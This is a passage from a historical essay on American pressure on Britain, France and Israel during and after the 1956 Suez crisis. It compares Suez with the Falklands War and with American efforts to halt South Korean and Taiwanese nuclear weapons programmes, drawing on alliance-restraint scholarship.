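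British and French troops in Egypt had some indirect protection. The White House had publicly committed the United States to opposing any Soviet force that entered the region, which would have included an army sent to fight the British. But the commitment rested on UN resolutions that also called for the British and French to leave, and it gave them no right to American help if they stayed and kept fighting.

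It was also poorly suited to the danger American intelligence took most seriously. According to the State Department, the Joint Intelligence Committee concluded on 6 November that the Soviet Union would probably intervene in a limited way with volunteer air crews. If pilots in Egyptian or Syrian aircraft had bombed British troops, Washington would have had to decide whether this counted as a Soviet attack. On 7 November Eden told Eisenhower that two unmistakably Russian planes had attacked British air facilities. A British reconnaissance aircraft had been lost over Syria around that time, but Maloney notes that Syrian pilots flying British-built Meteor jets had shot it down.

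Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to solve the problem by removing the troops. Dulles thought the troops had to leave within about a week or the "fire will go on burning". Eisenhower had already urged Eden to accept a UN force with no soldiers from the five great powers, so that the Soviet Union would have no excuse to join it. Eisenhower wrote that "Any attack on UN force would meet immediate reaction from all UN", a stronger assurance than he had offered the British soldiers whom the force would replace.

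Eisenhower also made talks about the Soviet threat depend on withdrawal. Eden and Mollet wanted to come to Washington to discuss, among other things, "what the Bear will do and what we would do" in response. Eisenhower agreed at first, then telephoned Eden to postpone the visit. Dulles suggested that the British and French should have their troops out of Egypt before any meeting, and Eisenhower said he could put this in a telegram that afternoon. By 13 November both allies were complaining that Washington was missing the point because "it is Russia that is moving in", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation Between the President and the Acting Secretary* (1956).

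Eisenhower held back joint planning against the Soviet Union in the Middle East, even though he believed it was urgent. He was willing to accept some military risk to get British and French troops out of Egypt, so the dispute over Egypt was not entirely separate from the defence of the allies. He did not, however, threaten to leave London or Paris undefended.

### Did American opposition invite the threats?

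Alphand thought the Americans had helped bring about the Soviet threats. He told Murphy "in an accusing tone" that anyone could have foreseen them, and that the West would be trapped if it let Moscow divide it. Murphy answered that the Americans had foreseen trouble for months, which was why they had opposed an attack on Egypt. He thought the attack had let the Soviet Union divert attention from Hungary.

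The timing gives Alphand some support. On 31 October Eisenhower told the American public that the United States "was not consulted in any way" about the attack (American Presidency Project's *Radio and Television Report to the American People*). The same day, Khrushchev was still publicly accusing the Americans of collusion with Britain and France, and he made no specific threat. Five days later, when the allies were plainly divided, he threatened Britain and France and invited the United States to join him. That invitation, which Bulganin sent to Eisenhower, would have made no sense if the United States had been supporting the invasion.

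But the Soviet Union had made similar threats before the split between Washington and its allies was public. By his own account, Khrushchev told Eden and other British ministers during a visit in April that "we had rockets of various ranges". Britain and the United States were then secretly planning together against Nasser. In August he warned the British and French ambassadors that the Arabs would not stand alone, and talked of sending volunteers. Besides the split, two other things had changed by 5 November. Soviet troops had gone back into Budapest the day before, which gave Khrushchev a strong reason to draw attention away from Hungary, and British and French troops had just landed in Egypt.

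Eisenhower believed that supporting the attack, or staying silent about it, would have helped Moscow more than opposing it. Before the letters arrived, he wrote that the United States had to lead at the UN, partly to stop the Soviets from seizing "a mantle of world leadership" (the State Department's *Memorandum by the President*). A united front might have made Khrushchev more careful, as Alphand assumed, but it would also have tied the United States to a war that Eisenhower thought would turn Asia and Africa against the West. If Khrushchev had sent volunteers anyway, the Americans would have been in the fight.

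American opposition probably made the Soviet threats less risky to issue and influenced their form, but I doubt that it caused them. Washington is easier to criticize for its silence afterwards. It could have opposed the invasion and still warned Moscow at once against attacking Britain or France. The White House could have included that warning in its statement of 5 November without committing Eisenhower to anything he did not already believe. TIME wrote that this "still needed to be said publicly" when Gruenther spoke on the 13th. Nobody in the conversations with Alphand or at Dulles's bedside proposed delaying the warning to frighten the allies, so the omission seems more likely to have been an oversight. Either way, British ministers did not have that warning when they had to decide on 6 November whether to stop the war.

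## Why did Britain, France and Israel respond differently?

Britain and France left Egypt in December 1956, and Israel stayed until March 1957. The run on the pound explains most of Britain's haste. But Israel, much the poorest of the three, held out longest, and France, which had arranged credit in advance, still stopped fighting when Britain did. Washington could put pressure on Britain simply by refusing to help, whereas pressuring Israel required active steps, and Congress objected.

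### What each ally could lose

Britain was vulnerable because other countries used its currency. In November, Macmillan described Britain to Humphrey as "the major banker for the world". Foreign governments and traders held large sums in pounds, and much of this was debt Britain had run up during the Second World War. *Down But Not Out* (Brock 2012), an honours thesis based mainly on American diplomatic records, explains that the sterling area also pooled its members' dollars. So a central bank in Asia that lost confidence in Eden could cost Britain dollars even if it had no quarrel with him.

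Oil added to the danger because Britain could buy Middle Eastern oil from its own companies for pounds but paid dollars for oil from the Americas. When Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, British officials put the loss to the balance of payments at £100 million a year, which Brock compares with a current account deficit of £419 million. Ministers had therefore seen the damage from losing one source of sterling oil, which helps explain why they were willing to fight for the canal. Britain's reliance on sterling oil also helps explain why the canal's closure hurt it so much.

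Few foreigners held French francs or Israeli pounds as savings, so few could sell them off. Boughton finds that speculation hardly mattered for either country, since neither had a convertible currency. France's problem was a slow loss of dollars through its trade deficit and the war in Algeria. The war cost $4 million a day by early 1958, according to Time's *France Corner of Blue*.

Israel relied partly on American money. Eisenhower recalled in his memoir *Waging Peace* that Humphrey estimated private American gifts to Israel at about $40 million a year, and sales of Israeli bonds in the United States at somewhat more. These sums mattered to a country of fewer than two million people that was still housing immigrants, though they were small beside the $279 million that Britain lost in November alone.

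| | Britain | France | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the United States | Dollars for the pound, oil | Oil, and dollars to buy it | Government aid, private gifts, bond sales |
| Protection against pressure | None arranged | IMF credit of $262.5 million | Support in Congress |
| Stopped fighting | 7 November | 7 November | 5 November |
| Left Egypt | December 1956 | December 1956 | March 1957 |

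Israel stopped fighting first because it had captured Sharm el-Sheikh and had nothing more to gain. Withdrawal dates are therefore a better guide than ceasefire dates to how each government responded to pressure.

### France's credit

France did arrange IMF credit before the invasion. The IMF's annual report lists a French stand-by arrangement of $262.5 million, starting on 17 October 1956. That was three days after General Challe presented his invasion plan to Eden and twelve days before Israel attacked. Jacobsson, the IMF's managing director, told the UN Economic and Social Council in April 1957 that the arrangement was half of France's quota.

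Those dates don't prove that France wanted the credit to pay for the war, since the deficit and Algeria were reason enough to borrow. But the French ambassador asked Dulles for dollars in September, which suggests that French officials were already thinking about what a closed canal would cost.

France drew none of the money while its troops were in Egypt. *International Monetary Fund*, a 1957 summary in the journal *International Organization*, dates the first drawing, of $40 million, to 14 February 1957 and the second, of $60 million, to 14 March. By the end of April France had drawn $160 million, enough to cover about forty days of the Algerian war at the rate *Time* gave.

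A stand-by credit could be valuable even if unused. The IMF regarded its stand-bys as "firm assurances", so once the board had approved the French request, Washington could no longer wait for France to apply and then object, as it did with Britain. To cut France off, it would have had to get the IMF to go back on a commitment, which would have been much more awkward.

France was better protected financially than Britain, because its IMF credit covered it against an American refusal to lend, yet it stopped fighting at the same hour. Mollet wanted to continue, but France relied on Britain militarily. A British general commanded the joint force, which depended on British bases in Malta and Cyprus, and France could not easily carry on alone once Eden had given up.

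France had a little more influence over the withdrawal. On 28 November Hammarskjöld learned that Lloyd would not make his promised statement the next day. In an aide-memoire, the United Nations attributed the delay to the need to consult the French and to further consultations in London. Lloyd made the statement on 3 December. France delayed the announcement by a few days at most, while Britain was losing dollars.

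### Could Britain have borrowed in September?

Macmillan had good reason to take similar precautions. On 28 August he admitted to reporters that Britain did not hold enough gold and was "very near the margin of safety". A few days later the government sent a large force to the eastern Mediterranean. As Macmillan left for the IMF meeting in Washington, Davenport complained in a column, *Suez and the Margin of Safety*, that the cost of the force would upset the balance Britain had only just achieved in its foreign payments. Sir Edward Bridges, the Treasury's senior official, had warned Macmillan on 7 September that Britain needed the fullest American support to protect the pound.

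The easiest money to get from the IMF was the *gold tranche*, the part of a member's quota that matched the gold it had paid in. For Britain this was $325 million, a quarter of its $1.3 billion quota. The IMF had promised in 1952 to give members "the overwhelming benefit of any doubt" when they drew this part, and a British delegate told the UN Economic and Social Council that the decision had made access "virtually automatic". Britain had no net debt to the IMF before December 1956, so it could probably have drawn the full amount in September without much argument.

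If Britain had drawn on the IMF in September, and nothing else had changed, its reserves would have stood at about $2.29 billion at the end of November instead of $1.965 billion. Macmillan would still have had to announce a bad month on 4 December, but the reserves would have been well above the $2 billion floor. He expected to lose at least another $300 million in December, which would have taken them to about $1.99 billion or less. On these figures, a September drawing would have delayed the fall below the floor by roughly a month.

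A credit worth half the quota, like France's, would have come to $650 million and given Britain perhaps two months more than it had with no credit. It would also have been harder to obtain, because the Fund would have had to waive its normal limit of a quarter of the quota in any twelve months. But the Fund often did so, and all but two drawings in the year to April 1957 needed a waiver. A member could also draw the second quarter of its quota on fairly easy terms if it was making "reasonable efforts to solve its problems". The United States let the French credit through in October, and it might well have done the same for Britain in September, when the American and British governments were still working together against Nasser.

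But Britain had a current account surplus, so suddenly borrowing several hundred million dollars would have raised questions about what it was planning. Traders could also have subtracted the loan from the published reserves. Klug and Smith found that traders had doubted the pound since July, so a drawing might have confirmed their fears. A stand-by would have been safer, because it would have shown that the Fund supported the pound without suggesting that Britain needed the cash that week. Humphrey offered both a drawing and a stand-by on 3 December, and the run ended.

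Macmillan arranged neither before the war. Kunz writes that since the crisis began "he had called the American shots wrong". On her account, the missing credit looks like a result of that mistake, since he expected the Americans to help and would have seen little need to prepare for a refusal. He also failed to pass on his officials' warnings fully to the rest of the Cabinet, so nobody else was likely to insist on either precaution.

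An extra month would have helped Britain, which might have used it to secure better terms for running the canal, or at least to make Washington reveal what else it was prepared to do. But it would not have reopened the canal or produced any oil, and the United States could still have refused the larger loan Britain eventually needed.

### Israel holds out

Washington began threatening Israel almost as soon as the fighting ended. On 7 November, Ben-Gurion told his parliament that the armistice with Egypt was dead. The same day, Hoover warned an Israeli diplomat that if Israel refused to withdraw, it could lose public and private American aid, face UN sanctions and even be expelled from the UN. Eisenhower wrote to Ben-Gurion urging withdrawal as a matter of "highest priority". Ben-Gurion replied that Israel would "willingly withdraw our forces" once it had made satisfactory arrangements with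 the UN about the international force entering the canal area.

That promise let Ben-Gurion decide what was satisfactory. Three months later Israel had left most of the Sinai but still held the Gaza Strip and the coast at the entrance to the Gulf of Aqaba. It wanted guarantees that Egypt would not use Gaza for raids or close the Straits of Tiran again. On 17 February the White House (1957) quoted Ben-Gurion's own letter and pointed out that the UN force was now in place.

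The statement also set out the American principle that UN members had promised to settle disputes peacefully, which seemed to rule out using "the forcible seizure and occupation of other lands as bargaining power". It said that Britain and France had left "promptly and unconditionally" and that Israel should do the same. This overstated Britain's willingness to leave, since the British had spent most of November seeking conditions and gave up only when they needed the money.

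In practice Eisenhower did bargain. Dulles had already given Israel a memorandum on 11 February explaining what the United States would do about Gaza and the gulf once Israel withdrew. The White House acknowledged that Israel had "legitimate grievances" and called the memorandum and the UN's resolutions the "maximum assurance that it can reasonably expect at this juncture". Because Israel had to withdraw first, Eisenhower could say that he had not rewarded it for leaving, even though Ben-Gurion could read in the memorandum what Israel would get.

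He wanted more, and Eisenhower turned to sanctions. The US government had already suspended much of its own aid, so the serious threat was to private money. On 16 February Eisenhower met Dulles and Humphrey in Georgia to discuss backing a UN resolution that would cut off private as well as official help. Americans could deduct many gifts to Israel from their taxable income, and the US government could end that deduction.

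Congress opposed punishing Israel. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, wrote to Dulles that it would be unfair to do so when the UN had not punished the Soviet Union over Hungary. William Knowland, the Republican minority leader, threatened to resign from the American delegation to the UN. Eisenhower called the leaders of both parties to the White House on 20 February but failed to win them over. That evening he told the country on television that the UN had "no choice but to exert pressure upon Israel". Two days later six Asian and African states proposed that all governments deny Israel military, economic and financial help.

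The Assembly never voted on that proposal. Over the next week Abba Eban, the Israeli ambassador in Washington, worked out a formula with Dulles, and the French helped draft it. On 1 March Golda Meir, Israel's foreign minister, told the General Assembly that Israel would withdraw fully. She said Israel would consider itself entitled to act in self-defence if anyone used armed force to stop its ships in the straits. The United States and other maritime powers supported free passage, though the American speech on Gaza was vaguer than the Israelis had expected. Eisenhower wrote to Ben-Gurion the next day that Israel would have no cause to regret its decision. Israeli troops left later that month, and UN soldiers took over at Sharm el-Sheikh.

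The assurances had value, since Israeli ships used the straits for the next ten years. But they proved weak in May 1967, when Nasser made the UN force leave and announced that he was closing the straits again. President Johnson accepted that the United States had made a commitment in 1957, but he could not assemble the naval force he wanted to reopen the straits. Israel went to war on 5 June.

### Why the poorest ally lasted longest

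Britain lost money every day that it waited. The United States could keep up the pressure without passing a law or winning a vote, but Eisenhower would have needed Congress to provide help on a large scale. According to Brock, he was already doubtful on 30 October about asking it for $600 million to $800 million for oil and other aid to Britain and France. Congress could therefore help Eisenhower put pressure on Britain by doing nothing. But its reluctance made it harder for him to put pressure on Israel, because sanctions would have required Washington to interfere with what American citizens did with their own money.

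Israel also had more to lose by leaving. British ministers had given up on removing Nasser by the time they agreed to withdraw, so keeping troops at Port Said served little purpose. Israel's troops at Sharm el-Sheikh were keeping its southern port open. Ben-Gurion also had a clear request that Washington could easily grant, and the support of France, which kept supplying him with arms.

American pressure did make Israel give up all the territory it had captured, which Ben-Gurion had badly wanted to avoid. But this took four months, and Washington had to make a public promise in return. Britain left six weeks after the ceasefire and received a great deal of money for doing so, but no comparable promise about the canal.

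### Britain goes back to Washington

Eden resigned in January 1957, and Macmillan set about repairing relations, meeting Eisenhower in Bermuda in March. Ioannes Chountis de Fabbri, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Britain's Suez catastrophe*, calls the repair genuine but thinks Britain had given up the belief that it could be close to Washington and still act freely abroad. Brock argues that the Americans began the reconciliation because they thought the alliance too valuable to lose over one quarrel, and that Britain kept considerable influence in the Middle East as their partner. The size of the December rescue fits Brock's argument. Chountis de Fabbri's view fits the later record, in which it is hard to find a British operation on the scale of Suez that went ahead against American wishes.

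In July 1958 Britain and the United States signed an agreement to share nuclear weapons designs, which American law had prevented since 1946. Britain's progress on its own weapons and the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, led to the agreement more directly than Suez did, though some writers treat it as a reward for Britain's good behaviour after the crisis. Britain had tested its own atomic bomb in 1952, decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, and tested one successfully in 1957. Sputnik's launch in October 1957 alarmed Congress into changing the law, and without it Congress might have made Macmillan and Eisenhower wait. Suez gave Macmillan a strong reason to want the agreement and Eisenhower a strong reason to be generous.

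Chountis de Fabbri also credits Suez with hastening the end of the empire and easing Britain's turn towards Europe. But decolonization was already well advanced. Sudan had become independent in January 1956, and Britain had agreed to independence for Ghana and Malaya before the war. Britain was also slow to turn towards Europe. It stayed out of the Common Market that six other European countries founded in 1957 and did not apply to join until 1961, so Suez can have been only part of the reason.

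### France, the bomb and the Common Market

French leaders drew the opposite conclusion to Macmillan, deciding that they should never again depend so heavily on their allies. On 30 November 1956, while French troops were still at Port Said, the defence ministry and the atomic energy commission signed a secret agreement to prepare for nuclear tests. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

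But the programme was older than the crisis. Pierre Mendès France's government had authorized secret work towards a bomb at the end of 1954, and French engineers were already building reactors that could produce plutonium. The main effect of Suez was probably to change minds. Mollet had taken office in early 1956 as a critic of a French bomb, and the Soviet rocket letters and the American reaction weakened his opposition considerably. It is hard to say whether France would have tested a bomb in 1960 without Suez, since Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, wanted one for reasons that went well beyond the crisis.

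The link between Suez and European integration rests on an anecdote. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, was in Paris with Mollet on 6 November when Eden telephoned to say that Britain was halting its military operation. Pineau later recalled Adenauer telling them that France and Germany now had to build Europe, and that Europe would be their revenge. The two governments settled several difficult points about the Common Market that day, and six countries signed the treaties in Rome the following March.

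France and West Germany had been negotiating since the summer of 1955, and officials had prepared the compromises before Adenauer arrived. Both countries would still have had commercial reasons to reach a deal without Suez. The crisis made it easier for Mollet to persuade a French parliament that had rejected a European army in 1954 to accept the treaties, and it probably brought the agreement forward by some months.

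France also still needed American money. It devalued the franc in the summer of 1957, and in early 1958 Jean Monnet was in Washington negotiating a new aid agreement. Time reported that the French government promised in return to keep its 1958 budget deficit to $1.4 billion. The negotiators avoided mentioning that ending the Algerian war would have been the quickest way to repair France's finances.

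### The reactor at Dimona

Israel got the most dramatic help, from France. In October 1957 the two governments signed agreements for a large reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and France secretly helped Israel acquire the means to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel. The United States later discovered the site and objected.

The cooperation began before the war. French and Israeli atomic officials had agreed in principle on a small research reactor in September 1956, and Shimon Peres, who ran Israel's defence ministry, pressed for more at Sèvres. Suez seems to have changed the scale of the cooperation. In a letter to Ben-Gurion on 5 November, Bulganin had put Israel's existence in question, and Israeli envoys who hurried to Paris found that France could not protect Israel from the Soviet Union. French ministers felt they owed Israel something after the joint campaign ended so badly.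 Israel would have wanted a bomb anyway, as Ben-Gurion had been interested in atomic weapons for years, but it might have struggled to find another supplier as willing as France.

### Did Eisenhower regret it?

Two men said Eisenhower later changed his mind. Richard Nixon, his vice-president, claimed in the 1980s that Eisenhower had called Suez his major foreign policy mistake. Max Fisher, a Republican fundraiser and leader of American Jewish organizations, recalled visiting Eisenhower in 1965. By his account, the former president said he should never have forced Israel out of the Sinai, and would have acted differently with a Jewish adviser. Michael Doran's *Ike's Gamble* (2016) emphasizes these stories and argues that Eisenhower came to see his whole approach to Nasser as an error.

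Nixon's and Fisher's accounts of Eisenhower's regret are weak evidence. Both reached the public long after Eisenhower died in 1969, when he could not correct them. Nixon himself thought the policy had been a mistake, and Fisher had spent years as the kind of adviser Eisenhower supposedly wished for. The two men also described different regrets. Opposing the Anglo-French invasion and making Israel withdraw in 1957 were separate decisions, and Eisenhower could have regretted one without the other.

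*Waging Peace*, which Eisenhower published in 1965, the year of Fisher's visit, is evidence against them, because in it he defended what he had done. Former presidents rarely admit mistakes in their memoirs, so the book doesn't settle the matter. Eisenhower may well have had private doubts by then, after watching Nasser grow closer to Moscow and a revolution overthrow Iraq's pro-British government in 1958. But nobody has produced a letter or diary entry in which he said he should have supported the invasion.

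Lloyd told a similar story in his memoir. He wrote that when he visited Dulles in hospital on 17 November 1956, the secretary of state asked him why the British had stopped. If Dulles did say it, he was complaining that they had failed to finish off Nasser, at a time when his own government was still refusing to lend them money until they left.

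## Is Suez typical of how patrons treat allies who act alone?

Patrons often try to restrain their allies, but seldom as publicly or as harshly as the United States did in 1956. In 1982 Washington helped Britain fight the Falklands War, though Washington would have preferred to avoid the war. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, mostly in private, to stop work towards nuclear weapons. Those two cases resemble an AI project more than an invasion does, because the allies were building a capability.

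### Research on restraining an ally

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the basic problem in a 1984 article, "The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics". A state that supports its ally firmly has less reason to fear that the ally will desert it. But a confident ally may take more risks, which makes the state more likely to be drawn into the ally's wars, a danger known as entrapment. If the state holds back, entrapment is less likely, but the ally may look for another protector or come to terms with the enemy.

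Which fear matters more depends largely on how much each ally needs the other. In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly because it feared losing its only dependable ally among the great powers. Snyder thought the trade-off was milder in the Cold War, when there were only two superpowers. Britain could not plausibly threaten to join the Soviet side, so Eisenhower took a smaller risk in refusing Eden than Germany would have taken in refusing Austria-Hungary.

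In *Leashes or lemmings?*, Pressman (2002) studied three Anglo-American disputes, over Iran in 1951, Indochina in 1954 and Suez, to find out when attempts to restrain an ally work. He concluded that capabilities, interests and communication explain success better than raw power, alliance norms or public opinion do. The patron must have a way to influence the ally, care enough to use it, and make the ally understand that it will. In *Warring Friends* (2008), Pressman paid more attention to what stops a strong state from using its strength. Its leaders may disagree or have more urgent priorities, and the ally may deceive them.

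Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, examined West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969. He argued that an ally with a good security guarantee may still want its own bomb, contrary to what many scholars had assumed, because an ally in a dangerous place can never be sure that its patron will still protect it in twenty years. To stop the ally, the patron has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally continues and promise to maintain it if the ally stops. A promise alone would let the ally keep both the protection and the programme, while a threat alone would give it even more reason to want a bomb. Gerzhoy expected this combination to work when the ally depended heavily on the patron's military protection.

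Miller (2016), reviewing Gerzhoy's article in *Article Review 50*, found the West German evidence convincing but asked how much reassurance is enough. West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and had access to American nuclear weapons. It still became interested in a bomb again after President Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for NATO members to run a nuclear fleet together.

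Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, made a more basic objection. If fear of abandonment makes an ally want a bomb, threatening to abandon it should make the problem worse. He thinks patrons do better with economic and technological pressure, where they have that leverage. Gerzhoy would answer that the ally can avoid abandonment by complying, but a frightened ally may not believe that. Korda (2018) takes a middle position, warning that relying only on guarantees or only on threats is likely to encourage the ally to keep its nuclear options open. Suez gives Lanoszka some support, since Washington used financial and oil pressure to get Britain out of Egypt and never threatened to leave London undefended.

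### When does a patron use coercion?

These authors mostly explain whether pressure works, but a patron that expects to fail has less reason to try. Their arguments therefore suggest four conditions under which a patron will coerce an ally, although none of them lists all four together:

- The ally's venture does serious harm to the patron's own strategy.
- The ally depends on something that the patron can withhold.
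- The patron's government is united enough to withhold it.
- The patron expects to keep the alliance afterwards, or can afford to lose it.

Suez met the first condition easily, since Eisenhower expected an attack to turn much of Asia and Africa against the West. Britain met the second because it needed dollars and oil within weeks, though France and Israel were less exposed.

American leaders were fairly united in wanting to make Britain wait, despite some dissent in the State Department and other agencies. Washington was more divided in 1957 over sanctions on Israel, which Congress resisted.

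Eisenhower also had good reason to think the alliance would survive, because the Soviet Union had just threatened Britain and France, and only the United States could protect them. He was right about Britain, but France withdrew its forces from NATO's integrated command in 1966. Charles de Gaulle had many reasons for that besides Suez.

Communication is not on the list because it mainly affects whether the ally stops in time, though Pressman gives it great weight. Eisenhower never told Eden what consequences Britain would face if it attacked, and Eden hid the planned attack from him, so Washington had to force a withdrawal when it would have preferred to prevent the invasion.

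In *Friends Against Friends*, a 2025 dissertation on Suez and the Iraq crisis of 2002–03, Kwoun asks why a state would publicly restrain a close ally when the enemy is weak and both allies dislike it. Kwoun argues that the crisis becomes linked to an older disagreement between the allies, because the outcome of one will set a precedent for the other. In 1956 the older disagreement may have been over colonialism. If so, the harm that provokes a patron need not come from the venture itself, and an ally that considers only the immediate dispute will underestimate how strongly its patron feels.

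### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. The next day the UN Security Council demanded that Argentina withdraw, and on 5 April a British task force began to sail. The United States had reasons to avoid taking sides. Argentina was also a US treaty partner, under the 1947 Rio pact, and was helping the US train rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, warned that supporting Britain would damage relations across Latin America.

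Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, spent most of April flying between the capitals in search of a settlement. On the 29th the Senate voted 79 to 1 for a resolution supporting Britain. The next day Haig announced that Argentina had rejected his proposals. The United States suspended arms exports and new export credits to Argentina and offered Britain supplies. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had already been speeding up deliveries. Britain received Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, intelligence, and large amounts of aviation fuel at Ascension Island, a British territory with an American-run airfield.

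President Reagan still tried to restrain Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister. On 31 May he telephoned her to suggest a ceasefire before Britain had won completely. She refused, and he did not punish her. Argentine forces surrendered on 14 June.

By the Falklands War in 1982, Washington could no longer put the same pressure on Britain as it had in 1956. Britain had let the pound float since 1972, so it had no fixed exchange rate to defend, and it produced its own oil in the North Sea. But its military campaign depended more directly on the United States than it had at Suez, and Washington could have slowed the supply of missiles and fuel. The case is therefore hard to reconcile with any theory that explains coercion by dependence alone.

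The other conditions made coercion less likely. The war was inconvenient for American policy in Latin America but did not threaten its main aims. The administration was divided. Refusing to help Britain would have done the United States considerable harm in NATO, because Thatcher had agreed to take American cruise missiles that many of her voters opposed. She was also open with Washington about what she was doing. But the Falklands are a poor test of how a patron treats an aggressive ally, because Britain was recovering territory that another country had seized.

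### South Korea, 1970–1978

The United States helped create the problem it later had to solve in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee had sent about fifty thousand troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, and thought this would prevent cuts to the American force in South Korea. In 1970 Nixon announced that he would withdraw one of the two American divisions there, reducing the force from 61,000 to 40,000 by June 1971. Vice-President Spiro Agnew made matters worse by telling reporters in Seoul that all the troops would leave within five years.

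By 1972 South Korea had a secret weapons programme, Project 890. Lanoszka blames the troop withdrawal, although he admits he has no direct evidence of the link. The programme needed plutonium, which a country can get by chemically separating it from used reactor fuel, a process called *reprocessing*. In 1974 a French company agreed to supply the design for a reprocessing plant, and South Korea was arranging to buy a suitable reactor from Canada. Park told his scientists to build bombs by 1977, according to a secret report to Henry Kissinger described in History News Network's *Secret South Korean Nuclear Weapons Program Created Anxiety in Washington in Mid-1970s*.

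Washington paid much more attention after May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. A South Korean bomb might also have alarmed Japan and upset the new American relationship with China. Over the next two years the Ford administration pressed the foreign suppliers as well as Park. It held up American financing for a South Korean power reactor and warned that the wider relationship was at risk. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and gave up the French plant in January 1976.

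The programme's end date is less clear. Lanoszka dates its cancellation to 1975, while Hayes and Moon, in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, treat Park's effort to obtain missiles, technology and nuclear material as lasting until 1978. South Korean scientists were still doing plutonium research in breach of international safeguards in the early 1980s. Lanoszka thinks the case has made American coercion look more effective than it was, because the programme was at an early stage and needed foreign equipment.

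The United States also had trouble reassuring South Korea. In 1977, when President Carter was planning to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States give his country the same nuclear protection as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, since South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its territory. Carter later dropped most of the withdrawal.

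### Taiwan, 1976–1978 and 1988

Taiwan's nuclear work was a more awkward problem for Washington, which was trying to normalize relations with China, which claims the island. In November 1972, nine months after Nixon visited Beijing, American intelligence judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a nuclear device. A research reactor it had bought from Canada could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The analysts doubted that Taiwan would test a device, because it might lose American protection.

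Taiwan also bought about 100 metric tons of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974, according to the Taipei Times (1999). In October 1973 the Americans learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. A visiting American team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and the foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, said his government had "definitely dropped" the idea.

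Declassified papers in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) show that in September 1976 the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, formally protested to Taiwan, citing what the State Department considered conclusive evidence that it was secretly trying to obtain reprocessing technology. Taiwan replied that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, then made the same commitment to Unger in person and offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work in its nuclear programme.

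In early 1977 inspectors found more suspicious work at the main research institute, and Washington made Taiwan redirect its research towards producing electricity. In the summer of 1978 American experts saw signs of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. In September Chiang promised again that Taiwan did not intend to develop nuclear weapons. He complained that the Americans were treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

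Three months later Carter announced that the United States would recognize the government in Beijing and end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Taiwan's nuclear work was not the reason, but the timing is a problem for Gerzhoy's argument, because the bargain he describes depends on the ally believing that the patron will keep protecting it if it complies. Taiwan made the promises Washington wanted and lost the treaty anyway, though it continued to receive American arms.

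The last confrontation came in January 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, the research institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, left Taiwan with his family. American officials then found a *hot cell*, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, that broke Taiwan's earlier promises, though it had not yet been used to separate plutonium. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the room and shut down the Canadian reactor, and insisted that President Lee Teng-hui sign another pledge. The defence treaty had ended eight years earlier, so the United States evidently did not need a formal alliance to have this much influence.

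### What separates the cases

The scores below are judgements, and it is easier to make them once the outcome is known.

| | Harm to American strategy | What the ally needed | American unity | Risk in coercing the ally | American response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | High | Dollars, oil | Fairly strong | Low | Withheld both until Britain agreed to leave |
| Falklands, 1982 | Moderate | Missiles, fuel, intelligence | Weak at first | High | Mediated for four weeks, then helped |
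| South Korea, 1974–76 | High after India's test | Troops, loans, reactors | Fairly strong | Moderate | Private warnings, pressure on suppliers |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 and 1988 | High | Protection, arms, nuclear cooperation | Strong | Low | Private demands, inspections |

All four allies depended on Washington, so dependence can't explain why it coerced three of them and helped the fourth. The harm to American strategy and the risk of coercing the ally varied more between cases, but four cases are too few to show which was more important.

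*Defending frenemies* examines American policy towards the nuclear programmes of South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and Pakistan, the last two of which got the bomb. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan as a route for sending weapons to rebels fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and it kept aid flowing while Pakistan moved towards a bomb. It cut off that aid in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Pakistan's programme was more advanced by then, but the United States also needed Pakistan much less.

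In 1969 Nixon and Golda Meir reached an understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel about its nuclear weapons as long as Israel did not test or announce them. *Liberal norms or coercive counterproliferation* (2025) counts Israel and India as liberal states whose bombs Washington accommodated, and says it is unclear how Washington would respond to a South Korean bomb. Shared political values may therefore protect an ally that builds something its patron dislikes, though they did not protect Britain in 1956.

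### The cases that leave few records

Suez is famous because Britain went ahead and the United States punished it in public, so a list of famous cases will make patrons look harsher than they are. In an invented example, allies consider a hundred risky ventures. They drop sixty after a quiet warning, the patron lets thirty-five go ahead, and five end in a public fight. The patron coerced allies in only five of the forty ventures that went ahead, but a historian who knew only about those five would think that patrons always coerce allies who act alone.

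Overlooking the sixty dropped ventures creates the opposite distortion. Patrons seem less influential than they are, because these are the cases where restraint succeeded. Britain itself dropped one of them. When Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, British ministers considered seizing the refinery at Abadan by force. The Truman administration objected, and Clement Attlee's Cabinet dropped the idea that September, partly because it did not want to break with Washington. Few people outside the field remember this, because there was no invasion.

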